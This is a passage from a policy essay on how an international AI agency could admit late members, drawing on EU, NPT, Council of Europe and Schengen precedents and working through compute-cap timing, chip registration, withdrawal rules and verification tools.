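The nearest substitute is research on EU directives, which are laws that each member country must write into its own legislation by a set date. *Complying with Europe* (2005), by Gerda Falkner and three colleagues, follows six directives on workers' rights through the 15 countries that were then members, about 90 cases in all. Although these were rich countries with working courts and the task was to pass a law, in most cases the national law was not essentially correct until at least two years after the deadline. Some governments objected to the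 directive, but others had overworked ministries, misread the text or delayed the law to combine it with another reform.

The European Commission's scoreboard shows that lateness can fall. In 1997 the average member state had failed to report national laws for 6.3% of the single-market directives that were due, and by 2014 the figure was below 1%. During those years the Commission published each country's score, governments agreed on targets, and from 2009 the EU's court could fine a country for this failure without first giving it another chance to comply. Nobody can say how much each of these contributed. The figures also measure only whether governments reported laws, not whether anyone obeyed them.

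These results make it likely that some new members of an AI agency would be late in setting up laws, regulators and chip registers, even if they tried to meet the deadlines. The agency can plan for this by allowing extensions and making each delivery of chips depend on meeting the previous target, as the ozone fund did with its payments. The ban on forbidden training needs the other kind of clause, with one date, no routine extension and a loss, known in advance, for missing it.

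Such a clause would be hard to enforce against the United States and China under the MIRI draft, because their two-member council can amend the agreement. If both wanted another year, they could extend the deadline themselves, as the EU's lawmakers did in July. Lithuania needed the consent of countries that gained nothing from a delay. An AI agency could require the same by giving a vote on every extension to the members that have already stopped.

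## Whether pressure on a state survives its admission

A new member's deadlines, however strict, fall after it has joined. Critics of early entry think this wastes the best chance to change a state's behaviour. Existing members can withhold admission until an applicant reforms, but once it has joined they have to take something away, which is harder. Suspending or expelling a member usually requires a large majority, its allies may block it, and the other members may lose by it too. In an AI agency, an applicant would probably want access to advanced chips and a vote. If a government received both on joining, in return for a promise to close its largest training projects within two years, it would have most of its reward well before the deadline.

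Supporters of early entry reply that outsiders are even harder to influence. A state outside the agency doesn't have to declare its chips or admit inspectors, and it cannot break rules it never accepted. Once a state joins, inspectors can visit it, other members can judge its compliance, and the agency can pay for its new regulator and stop paying if the state doesn't set one up. If Chayes and Chayes were right that states that fall behind on their obligations mostly lack the means to comply, money and advice should achieve more than refusing them entry. Slovakia also kept its old reactor shut during the gas crisis of 2009, nearly five years after joining the EU.

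### North Korea's six years without a safeguards agreement

North Korea acceded to the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 December 1985. Fischer (1997) notes in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* that the Soviet Union was widely reported to have demanded this before it would supply nuclear power stations, which it never delivered. Moscow seems to have asked only for accession. The treaty also required North Korea to bring a safeguards agreement into force within 18 months, by June 1987, so that the IAEA could inspect all the nuclear material in the country.

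The IAEA then sent North Korea the wrong model agreement, one for inspecting individual facilities rather than a whole country. North Korea already had an agreement of that type, which had covered two research facilities since 1977, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). The agency discovered the mistake when the 18 months for reaching an agreement were nearly over, sent the right text and allowed another 18 months. That deadline passed in December 1988 without an agreement.

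The mistake can explain at most 18 of the 58 months by which North Korea missed its original deadline. For the rest, it was holding out for political concessions, above all the removal of American nuclear weapons from South Korea. A British minister told Parliament that by June 1990 North Korea was the only party to the treaty with significant nuclear facilities and no safeguards agreement (Hansard (1990)). The United States announced in September 1991 that it would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from bases abroad, and in January 1992 it and South Korea called off that year's main military exercise. North Korea signed the safeguards agreement on 30 January, and it took effect on 10 April.

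By then a reactor that North Korea had built itself had been running without inspection since 1986. The country's first declaration, in May 1992, listed this reactor, two much larger ones under construction and a plant for separating plutonium. Officials showed the inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it came from a single separation operation in 1990. Laboratory analysis pointed to several, so North Korea must have separated more than it had declared, though nobody could tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms. American satellite images also showed two undeclared buildings that looked like nuclear waste stores and that someone had tried to hide by planting trees.

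Samples from those buildings might have settled the question, but North Korea called them military sites and refused entry. In February 1993 the IAEA's board backed a demand for a special inspection. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty in three months, as the treaty allowed (International Peace Institute (2010)). The UN Security Council could agree only "to invite" North Korea to comply.

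The notice of withdrawal improved North Korea's bargaining position. On 11 June, the day before it was due to take effect, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend it. North Korea then argued, in a text that the United Nations (1994) circulated, that it now had a "unique" status under the treaty and owed only limited inspections. In October 1994 it agreed to freeze its programme in return for heavy oil and two modern reactors worth about $4 billion. Inspectors would have to wait at least five years to see the two suspect buildings. Fischer reports that American critics complained that North Korea was being paid to stop something it should never have started.

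The deal collapsed in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

The critics are right that Moscow should have made its offer of reactors conditional on a safeguards agreement in force rather than on accession. But keeping North Korea out of the treaty would not have got inspectors into its reactor any sooner, and once they arrived, they found within months that its declaration was false. Membership helped to expose the programme but did little to stop it. An AI agency could avoid Moscow's mistake by releasing no chips to a new member until inspectors had checked its first declaration. It should also have its standard inspection agreement ready before anyone joins.

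### Russia's promise on the death penalty

The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that later drafted the AI convention, voted on Russia's admission in January 1996, during a war in Chechnya. Few members of its Parliamentary Assembly thought Russia met the standards. In the debate, Lord Finsberg of Britain argued that influence "can be exerted only from the inside". Mr de Lipkowski of France added that the Council could always suspend Russia if things went badly wrong. His colleague Mr Briane doubted that anyone could make Russia keep its promises on time. He would have preferred to admit it "on probation", but the Council had no such status, so he voted for full membership.

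Russia promised to stop executions on the day it joined the Council of Europe, sign the protocol abolishing the peacetime death penalty within one year, and ratify it within three, according to the Parliamentary Assembly's *Russia's request for membership of the Council of Europe* (1996). It became a member on 28 February 1996. It broke the first promise almost immediately, and may have executed as many as 46 people in the following months, according to Council figures cited by the broadcaster RFE/RL. It signed the protocol on 16 April 1997, seven weeks late. The Russian parliament was due to ratify it by February 1999 but never did.

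The promise still had a considerable effect. Russia carried out its last known execution under federal authority in August 1996. In 1999 its Constitutional Court barred new death sentences until jury trials were available throughout the country. In November 2009, when that condition was about to be met, the court extended the ban until parliament ratified the protocol (JURIST's *Russia Constitutional Court extends moratorium on death penalty* (2009)). The ban held even though 52% of Russians wanted the death penalty restored in 2014, according to a survey reported in The Moscow Times' *Russian exit from Council of Europe could jeopardize death penalty moratorium* (2015). Russia kept the substance of its promise, though late, but never made the ban permanent in law.

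The Council made little effort to get Russia to keep its promises. A week before Russia joined, a British minister said that governments would want "a broad political assessment" of those promises, not a detailed one (Hansard, 1996). The Assembly was supposed to report on Russia at least every two years, but Frunda and Gross (2012), in *The honouring of obligations and commitments by the Russian Federation*, count only two earlier full reports, from 2002 and 2005. They attribute the delays to Russia's size, its elections, its war with Georgia and turnover among the people writing the reports.

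Suspension proved a weak threat. The Assembly suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights in 2000 over Chechnya and again in 2014 over Crimea, but never over the death penalty. Russia stopped paying its contribution to the budget in 2017 and regained its voting rights in 2019 without leaving Crimea. The Council expelled it in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Ukraine joined in November 1995 on much the same terms as Russia and also continued executing people. *Abolition of the death penalty in Europe* (1996), from the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, condemned the executions. The Assembly repeatedly threatened action against Ukraine's delegation, and Ukraine ratified the protocol against the death penalty in 2000, about a year and a half late. Latvia, which had also missed its deadline, ratified in 1999. Both governments wanted closer ties with the rest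 of Europe, and Latvia was trying to join the EU. Russia had much less to gain from pleasing the Council, and the Council was more afraid of losing it. An AI agency would face the same imbalance with a member that had many chips of its own.

Lord Finsberg had also wanted ordinary Russians to be able to take their government to the European Court of Human Rights. Admission gave them that right, and by 2012 the court had issued more than 150 judgments on abuses in the North Caucasus. But victims had no means to enforce the judgments, and Frunda and Gross found that the people responsible still mostly went unpunished.

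### Bulgaria, Romania and sixteen years of reports

The EU had stronger tools when it admitted Bulgaria and Romania on 1 January 2007. Both countries still had serious problems with corruption and weak courts, and Bulgaria also had powerful organised crime. Their accession treaty, signed in April 2005, set the date of entry and allowed a delay of at most one year. Both governments knew that the worst result of failing to reform was to enter in 2008, so much of the pressure had gone before they joined.

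The European Commission set up a Cooperation and Verification Mechanism to keep up the pressure on Romania and Bulgaria after they joined the EU. It gave Romania four goals and Bulgaria six, and reported regularly on their progress. For the first three years, the EU could also have refused to recognise some of their court decisions, but it never did. The mechanism had no end date and no fines of its own.

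The reports had some force because the EU could still withhold other benefits. In 2008 the Commission froze several hundred million euros of aid to Bulgaria because of fraud and poor management, and Bulgaria permanently lost €220 million of it. Several governments, led by the Netherlands, also used the reports as a reason to keep Bulgaria and Romania out of the Schengen area, where people cross borders without passport checks. The two countries had hoped to join in 2011 but did not join fully until 1 January 2025.

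Romania made more progress than Bulgaria, but it shows how easily progress can reverse. Its anti-corruption prosecutors were soon taking more than a thousand people a year to court, and a former prime minister went to prison in 2012. In January 2017 the Commission thought the mechanism might soon end. A few days later, a new government issued a decree at night that would have decriminalised some abuses of office. The government withdrew the decree after hundreds of thousands of people protested, but in 2018 it forced out the chief anti-corruption prosecutor. The Commission responded with new recommendations. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that Romania had a legal duty to work towards the mechanism's goals, and Romanian judges could then use that ruling against their own government.

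The Commission closed the mechanism for both countries on 15 September 2023, after more than 16 years. It was satisfied with their progress, though Bulgaria had still convicted few senior politicians. By then, their long wait to join Schengen had become partly unfair. The Commission had declared both countries ready in 2022, but Austria blocked them over migration, which had nothing to do with courts or corruption. A reward loses its force if a state can meet the terms and still not receive it. An AI agency that withheld chips from a new member would need to fix the terms in advance and prevent a single rival state from adding more.

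### What studies of conditions before and after entry have found

Judith Kelley's *International Actors on the Domestic Scene* (2004) contains some of the critics' best evidence. She used statistics on government decisions and case histories to study disputes over the rights of ethnic minorities in Estonia, Latvia, Romania and Slovakia during the 1990s. European organisations sometimes relied on persuasion and sometimes made membership depend on a change in the law. Persuasion alone seldom worked against strong domestic opposition, but governments often gave way when membership was at stake.

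Kelley's cases end before any of the four countries joined the EU, so they cannot show whether compliance lasted. Ulrich Sedelmeier's *After Conditionality* (2008) examines that question using the Commission's records of legal action against members that broke EU law. In their first four years of membership, almost all of the eight formerly communist countries that joined in 2004 did better than almost all the older members, whereas they should have done badly if pressure ended with admission.

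Official records can fail to show that a law is not enforced. Gerda Falkner and Oliver Treib (2008) studied how three EU employment laws worked in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia. The parliaments had mostly passed what the EU required, but inspectors, courts and trade unions were often too weak to make employers obey. This suggests that an AI agency should not accept a licensing law as proof that a state controls its training runs.

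*Why No Backsliding?* (2010), by Philip Levitz and Grigore Pop-Eleches, compared new EU members' ratings for democracy and government before and after entry, and also compared them with those of other formerly communist countries. Reform slowed after admission but did not generally reverse. Levitz and Pop-Eleches thought that EU money and people's links with western Europe had helped to replace the pressure countries faced before admission.

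The article appeared in the year Viktor Orbán returned to power in Hungary. Over the next decade his government weakened the courts and independent media, and Poland's government took control of much of its judiciary after 2015. The EU cannot expel a member, and it can suspend a member's votes only if all the others first agree that it is seriously breaking the EU's values. Hungary and Poland promised to protect each other from this. Withholding money worked somewhat better. In December 2022 the other governments froze €6.3 billion meant for Hungary, and separate conditions blocked further funds. After Hungary passed judicial reforms the following year, the Commission released about €10 billion, though critics doubted that the courts had become independent.

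These studies concern courts, minorities and employment law in countries that badly wanted to join a wealthy bloc, so they are only a rough guide to how states would treat a cap on AI training. They suggest that pressure weakens after entry but doesn't disappear, and that four years of good behaviour is too short a period to show that the behaviour will last. The penalties that still worked after entry were mostly ones that the penalised state's allies could not block. If an AI agency tied chip deliveries to targets, as the ozone fund did with its payments, a failed inspection should stop the deliveries automatically, without a vote.

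### Joining, using the delay and leaving

A government under pressure can always threaten to leave, as North Korea did. A government might join an AI agency already planning to leave. It could reassure its rivals, buy chips as a member in good standing, continue its projects through a transition period, and leave just before its full duties began.

Miotti's treaty would do little to stop a state from joining, building up chips and then leaving. A new member would have to obey the cap on training within a month, but it could acquire as many chips as it liked. To leave, it would only have to declare that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, a formula from the nuclear treaties, and wait six months. It could then keep all its chips and train without a limit, with no penalty for leaving. But the treaty gives members no special access to chips, so a government planning to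 leave would gain little from joining except cover for its buildup.

Scher and colleagues foresaw part of this plan, writing that it would be especially concerning if a country joined, built up a chip industry and then withdrew. Their draft is therefore stricter about chipmaking machines than about the chips themselves, which last only a few years. The whole Executive Council must agree to the sale of such machines, and it must consider the risk that the buyer will leave. The council can also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no member can stockpile them for a breakout.

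A state that wanted to leave would have to spend its 12-month notice period handing over or disabling its covered chip clusters and chip-making machines, and helping inspectors confirm that it could no longer build dangerous AI. After it left, the other members could use the same last-resort measures against it as against any outsider. On paper, a state that used its delay and then left would end up with less computing power than it had when it joined.

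These duties depend on the cooperation of a government that has just decided to leave. It could keep its chips and refuse to admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea, and they mention some stronger methods that their draft leaves out. For example, the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or members could place important data centres in third countries.

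Such controls would suit late joiners particularly well. The agency could require them before delivering the first chips, when the new member still had a reason to agree, and they would keep working even if the member later stopped cooperating. They would not cover chips that a country already owned or made itself, so they would be weakest against China and the United States. Either country could also block a challenge inspection of its own sites, because the draft requires the Executive Council to approve each inspection by consensus.

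Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, approaches withdrawal from the leaver's side and recommends only four months' notice. The paper imagines a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up with the members, who would then need to resume development quickly. Four months is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause at all. (The paper's survey of older treaties gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months, but Article X sets it at three.)

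A short notice period for withdrawal would be risky in an agreement with staggered entry, because states could more easily join and then leave. Finke's proposal would also end the agreement after five years unless the members agreed on how to continue. A founding member with a two-year transition period would owe the full duties for only three years, and a country that joined in the fourth year on the same terms might never owe them.

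Drafters could close part of this gap with a rule from the Paris climate agreement. A country may not give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement took effect for it, and then has to wait another year to leave. An AI treaty could forbid notice until, say, two years after a member's transition period ended. It should also require a state that suspends its notice to restart the full notice period, so that it cannot later leave on one day's notice, as North Korea claimed it could. Neither Miotti's treaty nor the MIRI draft has either rule.

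The United States waited out the Paris Agreement's waiting period for withdrawal. It announced in June 2017 that it would leave, and formally left in November 2020. But it said on the day of the announcement that it would stop carrying out its climate pledge, so for more than three years it was a member in little more than name. A government that did the same in an AI agency would still have to give inspectors access, and the other members would at least have warning that it planned to leave.

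## How long a delay is safe when AI moves fast

A member's chips can keep working while it waits for its full duties to begin or serves out its notice before leaving. The harm they could do in that time depends mainly on how many there are. A two-year delay would raise little concern if a country had only a dozen advanced chips, but a country with 100,000 in one building could exceed the MIRI draft's training cap in an afternoon.

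### From chips to days

A short formula gives the time a cluster needs to reach a training cap:

t = C / (N × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × u)

Here t is the time in seconds, C is the cap in FLOP, N is the number of H100-equivalents, and u is the share of their capacity that the training run uses. The figure 9.9 × 10¹⁴ is the number of operations per second an H100 can perform in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits.

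A cluster of 1,000 chips with u = 1 would reach a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a million seconds, or 12 days. The time is inversely proportional to the number of chips. A cluster of 100,000 would take under three hours, and a cluster of 100 about 117 days. Sixteen chips, the most that anyone may keep outside a monitored facility, would take about two years.

These times assume full use of a chip's FP16 speed (u = 1). A developer could reach that speed by running an H100 at half its speed in FP8, an 8-bit format, because the chip is about twice as fast in FP8 and the draft counts each FP8 operation in full. Scher and colleagues consider this level of use optimistic but realistic, and negotiators should plan for it because they need to know how soon a capable developer could reach the cap. A well-run project using FP16 would get perhaps half of the chip's FP16 speed, which would double all these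 times.

The safe delay is shorter for existing models, because 1,000 chips would reach the draft's lower limit for them, 10²³ FLOP, in 28 hours. Several clusters can also train one model together, with some loss of efficiency. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, cautiously assume that this loss will be small, so inspectors would have to watch small data centres as well as large ones. On that assumption, N should be the total number of uninspected chips in a country, however many buildings they are in.

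### MIRI's registration schedule

An appendix to the MIRI draft sets dates by which authorities should have found and registered clusters of each size. The table's times to reach the cap assume that the clusters run at full capacity.

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Registered by | Time to the cap for the smallest | Time to the cap for the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours | Under 3 hours for 100,000 chips |
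| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 117 days | 12 days |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 2 years | 117 days |

Each date suits the smallest cluster in its band, which would need about that long or slightly longer to reach the cap. The largest clusters get far too long. A cluster of 999 chips could reach the cap in 12 days but has until day 100, enough time for eight runs of that size. A cluster of 9,999 chips could also complete eight such runs by day 10.

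Drafters could use narrower bands, or give each cluster its own date. Dividing 11,700 by the number of chips gives the days to the cap, so a cluster of 999 would have to register by day 12 and one of 300 by day 39. But such clusters would be hard to find that fast. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to locate, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

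The schedule also conflicts with the draft's own article on chips, which sets a 120-day limit for every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The appendix expects owners to report all such clusters by day 100, so the two years may be meant for finding unreported ones. But the article requires the member to find those by day 120 as well. A country that followed the appendix could be in breach for about 20 months.

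A note to the same article describes an even slower alternative, with ten days for sites above 100,000 chips and another 30 for those above 10,000. In those 40 days, a site with 10,000 chips could complete 34 runs at the cap.

Scher and colleagues rely partly on preparation to close these gaps. Before the agreement takes effect, governments should already be tracking clusters above 1,000 chips, preparing shared facilities and training staff. Companies that see the agreement coming could install cameras, as well as devices that limit the speed of links between chips, so that inspectors would only have to check the equipment. On the first day, staff would go to the major data centres to stop anyone removing chips.

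They also expect the largest sites to be easy to spot. One H100 draws about 700 watts, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city, and its transmission lines are visible in satellite images. Relatively few sites hold most of the world's AI chips, so the agency could register a majority of the chips within days, even if registering a majority of the clusters took much longer.

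The evidence that outsiders can detect sites of 10,000 chips is thin. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, uses the same figure but warns that it rests on a single analysis. That analysis showed that outsiders can detect a site of that size, but did not establish the smallest site they could detect. The paper also says deliberate concealment needs more study. Sales records have gaps too. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

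A country that joins late would probably have missed the founders' preparation. The agency could require similar preparation before admitting it, or ask it to first accept inspectors under provisional application.

### What longer delays would allow

Older treaties often measure their transition periods in years. The table shows how much training computation 100,000 H100s could perform over delays of different lengths.

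| Delay | Where the period comes from | Computation, as a multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Miotti's treaty, before it binds a new member | About 260 |
| 90 days | The nuclear weapons ban, for removing another state's weapons | About 770 |
| 120 days | The MIRI draft, for registering chips | About 1,000 |
| 2 years | The Chemical Weapons Convention, for starting destruction | About 6,200 |
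| 10 years | The nuclear weapons ban, for destroying an arsenal | About 31,000 |

MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the draft, cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, the first of them GPT-4. That threshold is ten times the cap. It would take 100,000 H100s 28 hours to perform that much computation, and in 120 days they could complete a run a hundred times larger.

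The ten-year figure is somewhat artificial, because AI chips typically last only a few years and nobody would train one model for a decade. But a country with a growing AI industry would keep buying chips, so the real total could be higher.

These totals matter differently when the agency defers a duty than when it defers verification. If the agency defers the cap itself, the other members can estimate the total from the new member's declared chips and write a smaller allowance into the entry terms. The delay they accept then depends on how large a model they are willing to let the newcomer train, which is a political judgement.

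If the cap binds at once but nobody can check it for 120 days, a dishonest country could use up to 1,000 times the compute the cap allows while honest countries stay under it. The other members can't tell which countries are complying, and an allowance would not help because nobody is measuring. Such a delay is safe only if it is shorter than the time the unchecked chips need to reach the cap, which is under three hours for 100,000 chips. Inspectors who arrive later may find that a company's logs don't match its electricity use, but the model will already exist.

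### Why a fixed cap gets weaker

Training methods improve during a delay. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After one year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore match a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP using today's methods, and after two years it would match one of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Progress may now be faster than this estimate, since AI systems have begun to do some of the research.

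To keep the same protection, the agency would have to lower its limits at the same rate. The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to about five after a year and to a single chip after two and a half. After a year, a thousand chips would reach the reduced cap in four days instead of 12. MIRI published its schedule in November 2025, so by this estimate a version for the end of 2026 should move about three times as fast.

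The draft would ban research into better training methods to slow this decline. A transition period that postponed the research ban along with the cap would let a newcomer's laboratories keep finding such methods, which could then spread to other countries. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. The research ban should therefore apply from the first day, even in a country with very few chips.

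A pause also becomes easier to break as countries acquire more chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop advancing their models but keep adding computing capacity, which doubles every six months. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, but after two years it would need less than six months.

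As this time shrinks, each country has less chance to respond to a secret project and must spend more on monitoring to deter one. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's main example, cooperation can last 18.9 months. It can last 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, but cannot start if monitoring costs twice as much. Rivals with equal computing power have less time, because a follower with as many chips as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, even at the start.

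Negotiators should not rely on these exact months, because Gan assumes how much each country values the agreement and takes several other inputs from a fictional scenario. The more useful general point is that if the number of chips keeps growing, a two-year transition that was tolerable for a founding member may be too long for a country that joins in the third year. Limits on new chips during the transition would help.

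### How ready the verification tools are

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. A year later the tools were still at an early stage. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

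*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six methods that could each provide separate evidence of compliance. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff. Two use devices outside the chips. Network taps copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors measure things such as power use. The sixth uses security features inside the chips.

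| Method | Estimated lead time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Available at short notice | A small, loyal group may keep a secret |
| Devices outside the chips | Perhaps several months to build, and longer to install everywhere | They infer what the chips are doing, with a margin of error |
| New features inside the chips | 18 months to four years to develop, then about four years to spread | Existing chips lack them, and a rival may distrust the manufacturer |

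The estimate for outside devices comes from Harack and colleagues, who say the work might take as little as several months if governments and companies concentrated on it. The estimate for new chip features comes from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least mature.

Ansari took the figures from a 2024 report that Scher and colleagues also use, so the two works do not independently confirm them. Scher and colleagues cite the report's estimate that controls able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop. They knew of no significant progress since the report appeared, but hoped that owners could fit such controls to existing chips within one or two further years.

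Detection methods that depend on people are the most useful in the first months. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and any of them might have reported the project if it had been forbidden. But Baker and colleagues warn that as AI takes over more of the work, fewer people will need to know about a forbidden project.

Outside devices could miss too much computation to enforce a cap as low as MIRI's. Baker and colleagues think these devices suit the early years of an agreement, when it matters little if a small fraction of computation goes unrecorded. But if the devices could miss 2% of the work of 100,000 chips, the unrecorded work could equal the full output of 2,000 chips, enough for one run at the cap every six days. A cluster of this size would need further checks.

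Some simpler tools have also been tested only under easy conditions. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use when the cloud provider cooperates. Nobody had systematically tested how well it works when the operator tries to disguise the training.

The trials under way in mid-2026 were small. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot uses network taps and repeats some of the computation to check it. Another firm, Lucid Computing, was testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team controls Lucid's tests and publishes the failures as well as the successes.

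Export controls could provide a larger trial. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checking a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows the chip is close. Governments could use such checks against smuggling now and adapt them for an AI agreement later. Money alone may not make up for a late start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that some of the research has to happen in sequence and takes a long time.

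An agency that opened in the next year or two would depend on inspectors inside the data centres. They could make their work easier by slowing the links between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster links than running a finished model, so Scher and colleagues think slow cables could effectively prevent training while customers kept using existing models. Where even this was not possible, the owner could switch the chips off. Inspectors can confirm that chips are off far more easily than they can work out what running chips are computing, so a country that accepted the lost income could join before better verification tools were ready.

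### An entry schedule for an invented country

The following schedule is for an invented country, Arvonia, that joins an agency using the MIRI draft's thresholds. Arvonia has three clusters, of 200,000, 5,000 and 300 H100-equivalents. A company is 60 days into a 100-day training run on the largest cluster and has already used about 1,000 times the draft's cap on training compute. A new training run could reach the cap in 84 minutes on the largest cluster, 56 hours on the middle one and 39 days on the smallest.

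The schedule is meant to get inspectors to each site before its chips could reach half the cap. At the largest site, inspectors must therefore be in place before Arvonia joins.

| Date | What Arvonia must do | What a missed date triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before joining | Declare the three clusters and the training run, and admit inspectors to the largest site under provisional application | Membership does not begin |
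| Day 1 | Stop the run at its next checkpoint, start no run above 10²² FLOP without approval, and move no chips | Arvonia is in breach, the largest cluster must shut down, and members stop selling it chips |
| 24 hours after joining | Admit inspectors to the 5,000-chip cluster | The owner must switch the cluster off until they have checked it |
| Day 14 | Admit inspectors to the 300-chip cluster | The owner must switch the cluster off until they have checked it |
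| Day 120 | Move the 300 chips into a monitored facility and complete the chip register | The 300 chips stay off, and members stop selling Arvonia chips |
| One year | Pass a licensing law and open a national regulator | The agency decides on licences itself, and may allow one extension of six months |
| Two years | Finish searching for unreported clusters of 16 to 100 chips | The agency's inspectors join the search, and chip sales stop until it is finished |

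The 24-hour deadline is demanding but possible if a team is already in the country. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any registered cluster from an international airport within 12 hours.

From the first day, the largest cluster may run only existing models, over slowed links and with inspectors always on site. The agency and the company keep the unfinished model sealed until the members decide what to do with it. If the members let the company finish the run, the remaining 40 days would add about 680 times the cap, or 17 times the cap each day. Some governments might accept that to bring Arvonia in, but they would know how large a concession they were making.

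The duties that may wait are mostly legal and administrative. A late licensing law does not make Arvonia's chips more dangerous while the agency is deciding on licences. Penalties apply without a vote, because countries are more likely to meet deadlines when extra time is hard to get. Only members that have already stopped their own large training runs could vote on the single extension.

The weakest part of this schedule is its reliance on Arvonia's declaration. An undeclared cluster of 5,000 chips could also reach the cap in 56 hours, and keeping to these dates would not reveal it. Other governments can use the 30 days before Arvonia joins to compare the declaration with sales records, electricity use and their own intelligence. If they found a large discrepancy, they could postpone Arvonia's membership until it explained why.

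A smaller country could have much easier terms. If Arvonia had only the 300-chip cluster, the first inspection could wait two weeks, and only the cap and the research ban would have to apply from the first day.
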